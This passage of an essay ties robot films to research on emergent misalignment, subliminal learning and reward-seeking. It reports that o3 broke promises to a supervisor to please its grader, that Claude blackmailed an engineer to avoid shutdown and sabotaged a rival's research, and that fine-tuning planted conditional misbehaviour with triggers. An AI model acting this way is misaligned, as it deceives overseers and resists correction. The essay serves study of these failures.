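After fine-tuning, about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to a selection of questions were misaligned, meaning roughly that they were hostile or harmful, as were 5.9 per cent of its answers to a larger set. Without the fine-tuning, it almost never answered like this. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment. Another group got misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance.

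Betley's team also fine-tuned models on two other sets of examples, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code word for word but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models hostile in the original tests, so the flawed code alone can't explain the hostility. Betley's team suggested that secretly flawed code implies a writer who means harm, whereas someone helping a teacher can write the same code innocently. *Chappie* relies on a similar assumption, since its robot stays kind after committing thefts he believes are innocent.

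The innocent lesson was less harmless than it first looked. Dubiński and Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o, on the teaching examples. Almost none of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but when the team added a note about preparing materials for a class to each question, 7.1 per cent were. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. For GPT-4o, the figure with the note was only 0.3 per cent, so the result depends on the model as well as the lesson.

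The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Mixing harmful examples with harmless ones can evidently leave the harmful behaviour in place and confine it to situations that resemble the harmful examples. Good examples do still help. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, a model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41 per cent of the time, even when the questions came in a format that resembled its old coding exercises.

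Training can also make a model unsafe when the trainer means no harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples that are appropriate in their original setting can still lead to unsafe or discriminatory answers. The original effect also appears in newer models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese Qwen series.

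Training a model on careless code can make it talk about enslaving people. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers traced this effect to patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to kinds of character, the most important being a "toxic persona". In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for such patterns in four smaller models. They fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful advice, which made between 17 and 35 per cent of answers misaligned, and noted which patterns grew stronger. They then strengthened those patterns one at a time in well-behaved models. Strengthening one pattern, which normally responds to requests for an "evil" assistant, made 62 per cent of one model's answers misaligned.

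The bad lesson is thus a lever in Yudkowsky's sense, and it works because the model already contains a villainous character that the lesson can bring out. The model learned this character from human writing during pretraining; no engineer designed it. This partly answers a question that Yudkowsky and Rini left open, whether a machine could pick up human malice without anyone programming it in.

Real models seem easier to corrupt than the robots on screen. Chappie lives with armed robbers for days and still refuses to shoot anyone, while GPT-4o began praising Nazis after training on 6,000 short examples of bad code, though most of its answers were still acceptable. Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "not coherent", in that the same question may get a kind reply one time and a malicious one the next. A person who behaved that way would seem to lack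 a settled character rather than to be a villain.

### The teacher's character

Yolandi doesn't show Chappie her violent side, and he never picks it up. But in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire traits its teacher model never shows, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply containing anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student's training data doesn't include the instruction about cats, but when the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it may say "cat" far more often than before.

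According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), Cloud's team explained this by the starting point that teacher and student share. In a simplified version of the argument, both models begin with weights w, and learning to love cats moves the teacher to w + d, where d is small. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly Jd, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is positive if the student moves towards the teacher and negative if it moves away. It equals |Jd|², which is never negative. So if the steps are small, copying the teacher on any subject, even random numbers, never takes the student further from the teacher's weights and usually brings it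 closer. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that started from different weights, because its J is different.

In several experiments, the model's starting point mattered. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, which come from different developers, and failed in both directions. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding from preferences to skills. A Qwen model that had learned to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy answered some 11,000 unrelated requests. A fresh copy of the original model trained on those answers and became better at counting letters, though it stayed far below its teacher. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, no better than before training.

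Tang and colleagues then found weaker transfer between models that don't share a starting point. They used Pythia, a set of small models whose developers trained several versions with different random starting weights or with the same text in a different order, and made further versions themselves. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group, which would happen by luck in only about 4 per cent of runs or fewer:

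| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, but it is then usually tiny. The models in the table have 160 million weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. The strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the student's language ability got worse.

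Part of the hidden message lies in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only those frequencies. In three Pythia models, the random lists still passed on between 40 and 92 per cent of the preference. In OLMo models they passed on at most 36 per cent, so in those models the order of the numbers, or their relation to the question, must carry more of it.

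Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most experimenters fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that a liking for an animal passed from teacher to student only when the add-on was the right size, and not at all when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as its training examples, and in 13 per cent when there was no instruction, compared with 9 per cent before training. Tang and colleagues found that traits did transfer when they trained all the weights, but they used a much smaller model and a different training method. Both results could be right for the models tested, and neither suggests that every student picks up all of its teacher's traits.

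To the extent that a raiser's character passes to the pupil, it passes best when the two are very similar. None of the films has such a pair; Hogarth and the Giant, for example, are very different. The finding matters more to companies that train new models on the output of older ones, because a new model may pick up a bad trait even if every mention of it is removed from the training text.

### Passing the exam

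In *I Am Mother*, Daughter scores 93 per cent in her yearly exam just after lying to the examiner. Exams for AI models have a similar weakness. If a grader rewards honesty, a model that cares about honesty and one that does whatever the grader rewards will get the same marks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two models apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader wants.

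Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI change that belief and see whether the behavior changes too. They generate thousands of fabricated news articles, memos and papers. One copy of a model trains on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy trains on documents that swap these preferences. The documents cover both the grader and the leadership because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might reasonably assume that everyone else at OpenAI wants the same thing. The researchers also avoid stating the grader's preferences in the question, since a capable model may recognise that as a test.

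They applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
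|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model that kept its word 91 per cent of the time had documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. A copy whose documents swapped those preferences nearly always broke its word. Both mostly sided with the grader, but an examiner who saw only the first would probably call it honest. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was siding with the grader, and in one transcript it remarked that using the tool would be explicit deception, then used it.

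Højmark and colleagues first checked their method on models they had trained to please either graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, though on three of four sets of tasks it found that a model trained to please users slightly preferred graders. Their tests of o3 also included trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, though the trend was weak on some. Nearly all the tasks involved programming, and these versions of o3 were not released to the public. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that behaves well to get a high grade, but not how many of the models people use are like that.

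Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes behaved unethically in invented dilemmas, for example by sabotaging a rival's research to achieve its own goal. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but its failure rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

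Researchers got as good a result with far less text by training a model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This model also behaved better than the others in a broader assessment that didn't resemble its training. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained on imitation tests and almost never resorted to blackmail in them, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such tests.

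### Stories about machines

The Giant reforms by following the example of Superman, whom he knows from a comic. Language models are trained on text about Superman, but also on text about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model itself behaves.

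The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by commercial standards, on about 550 billion words and parts of words. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with nearly everything about AI filtered out, including science fiction about evil machines. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, written by other AI models, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's extra documents and well in the other's. These documents included news articles, passages of science fiction and summaries of film plots.

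The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. In one example, it is designing its successor and can make the new AI loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Some questions covered situations that also appeared in the extra documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had held back. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option:

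| What the model read | Familiar situations | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Text with AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples of AIs helped much more than adding bad ones hurt, and more than leaving out the subject of AI did. Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to be assistants in the usual way. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on extra stories of good AIs chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories of bad AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps training on many examples of bad behaviour makes it easier to teach a model to avoid it.

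Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and the researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind. But Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in a larger model. Their tests included a fictional scenario in which an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that Claude had little training for such situations and relied on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotage, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model most likely learned from science fiction how such an AI would act.

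Anthropic's researchers responded by training Claude on more fiction, together with documents about its constitution. The stories, written by a model, showed AIs following the constitution, and none were specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Because the stories and documents were used together, it is unclear how much the stories contributed to this drop, but in a separate experiment stories alone also reduced misconduct. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic was testing its own model, so it would be useful for another group to repeat this.

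Models can also take on traits from human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on 6,000 stories about people, some helpful and some dismissive, and the assistant took on the traits of the characters who most resembled it. It also stated in words an unwillingness that the characters had shown only through body language. If this holds for films, Roz, a domestic helper who asks what she can do for people, should influence a chatbot more than the Giant does. Unfortunately, the same should be true of the robot in *I Am Mother*, who patiently answers questions but also lies.

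Developers have long trained language models on fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares BERT, an older model trained on Wikipedia and novels, with a version trained only on Wikipedia, and finds that BERT learned about characters from the novels.

But training a model on text about villains doesn't automatically make it act like one. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the patterns behind emergent misalignment, and found many about villains and domination, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. They turned the pages into answers to questions and fine-tuned models on them. No more than 4.6 per cent of any model's answers became misaligned, and many answers became incoherent. When an AI model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the figure rose to 10.4 per cent and far fewer answers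 were incoherent. Text about villains may do little harm until training makes the assistant speak as one.

Scripts, reviews and plot summaries of films like these six may therefore contribute to what an AI model learns about being an AI, but nobody has measured how much. Tice and colleagues' filter removed technical papers and news about AI along with fiction, and the documents they added were machine-generated, so their results don't isolate the effect of films.

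### Mothers for the human race

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on AI, argued in a speech in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI needs maternal instincts (Shibu, 2025, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*). He expects AI to become much more intelligent than we are and to want to survive and gain more control, so he doesn't think we can keep it in check by force. According to Fortune (2025), the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, and he expects people to be in the baby's position.

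A baby has only limited control over its mother, however. It can make her get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Most babies also grow up and make these decisions themselves, whereas Hinton's proposal has no obvious point at which humanity would do the same.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. TechCentral.ie, which reports his view, adds that a machine could at best simulate care, and that simulated care doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave when incentives change. Thagard's objection is not decisive, because a machine might come to protect people without hormones. The worry about incentives is harder to answer. The late version of o3 kept its promises as long as it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A machine that had learned to act like a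 loving mother because it believed the grader rewarded that behaviour would pass any test of love that it recognised as a test.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. The Decoder reports that he called Hinton's idea a simplified version of one he had promoted for years, in which a system can act only to achieve goals that its builders set, within strict guardrails. These would include empathy, subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares the rules to animal instincts, though they are closer to Asimov's Laws, since engineers would write them in. In Chappie, Ninja persuades the robot that knives only put people to sleep. The knife rule might still have stopped Chappie, because it would apply whatever he believed about knives, but Ninja could have given him a weapon that the rules didn't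 cover.
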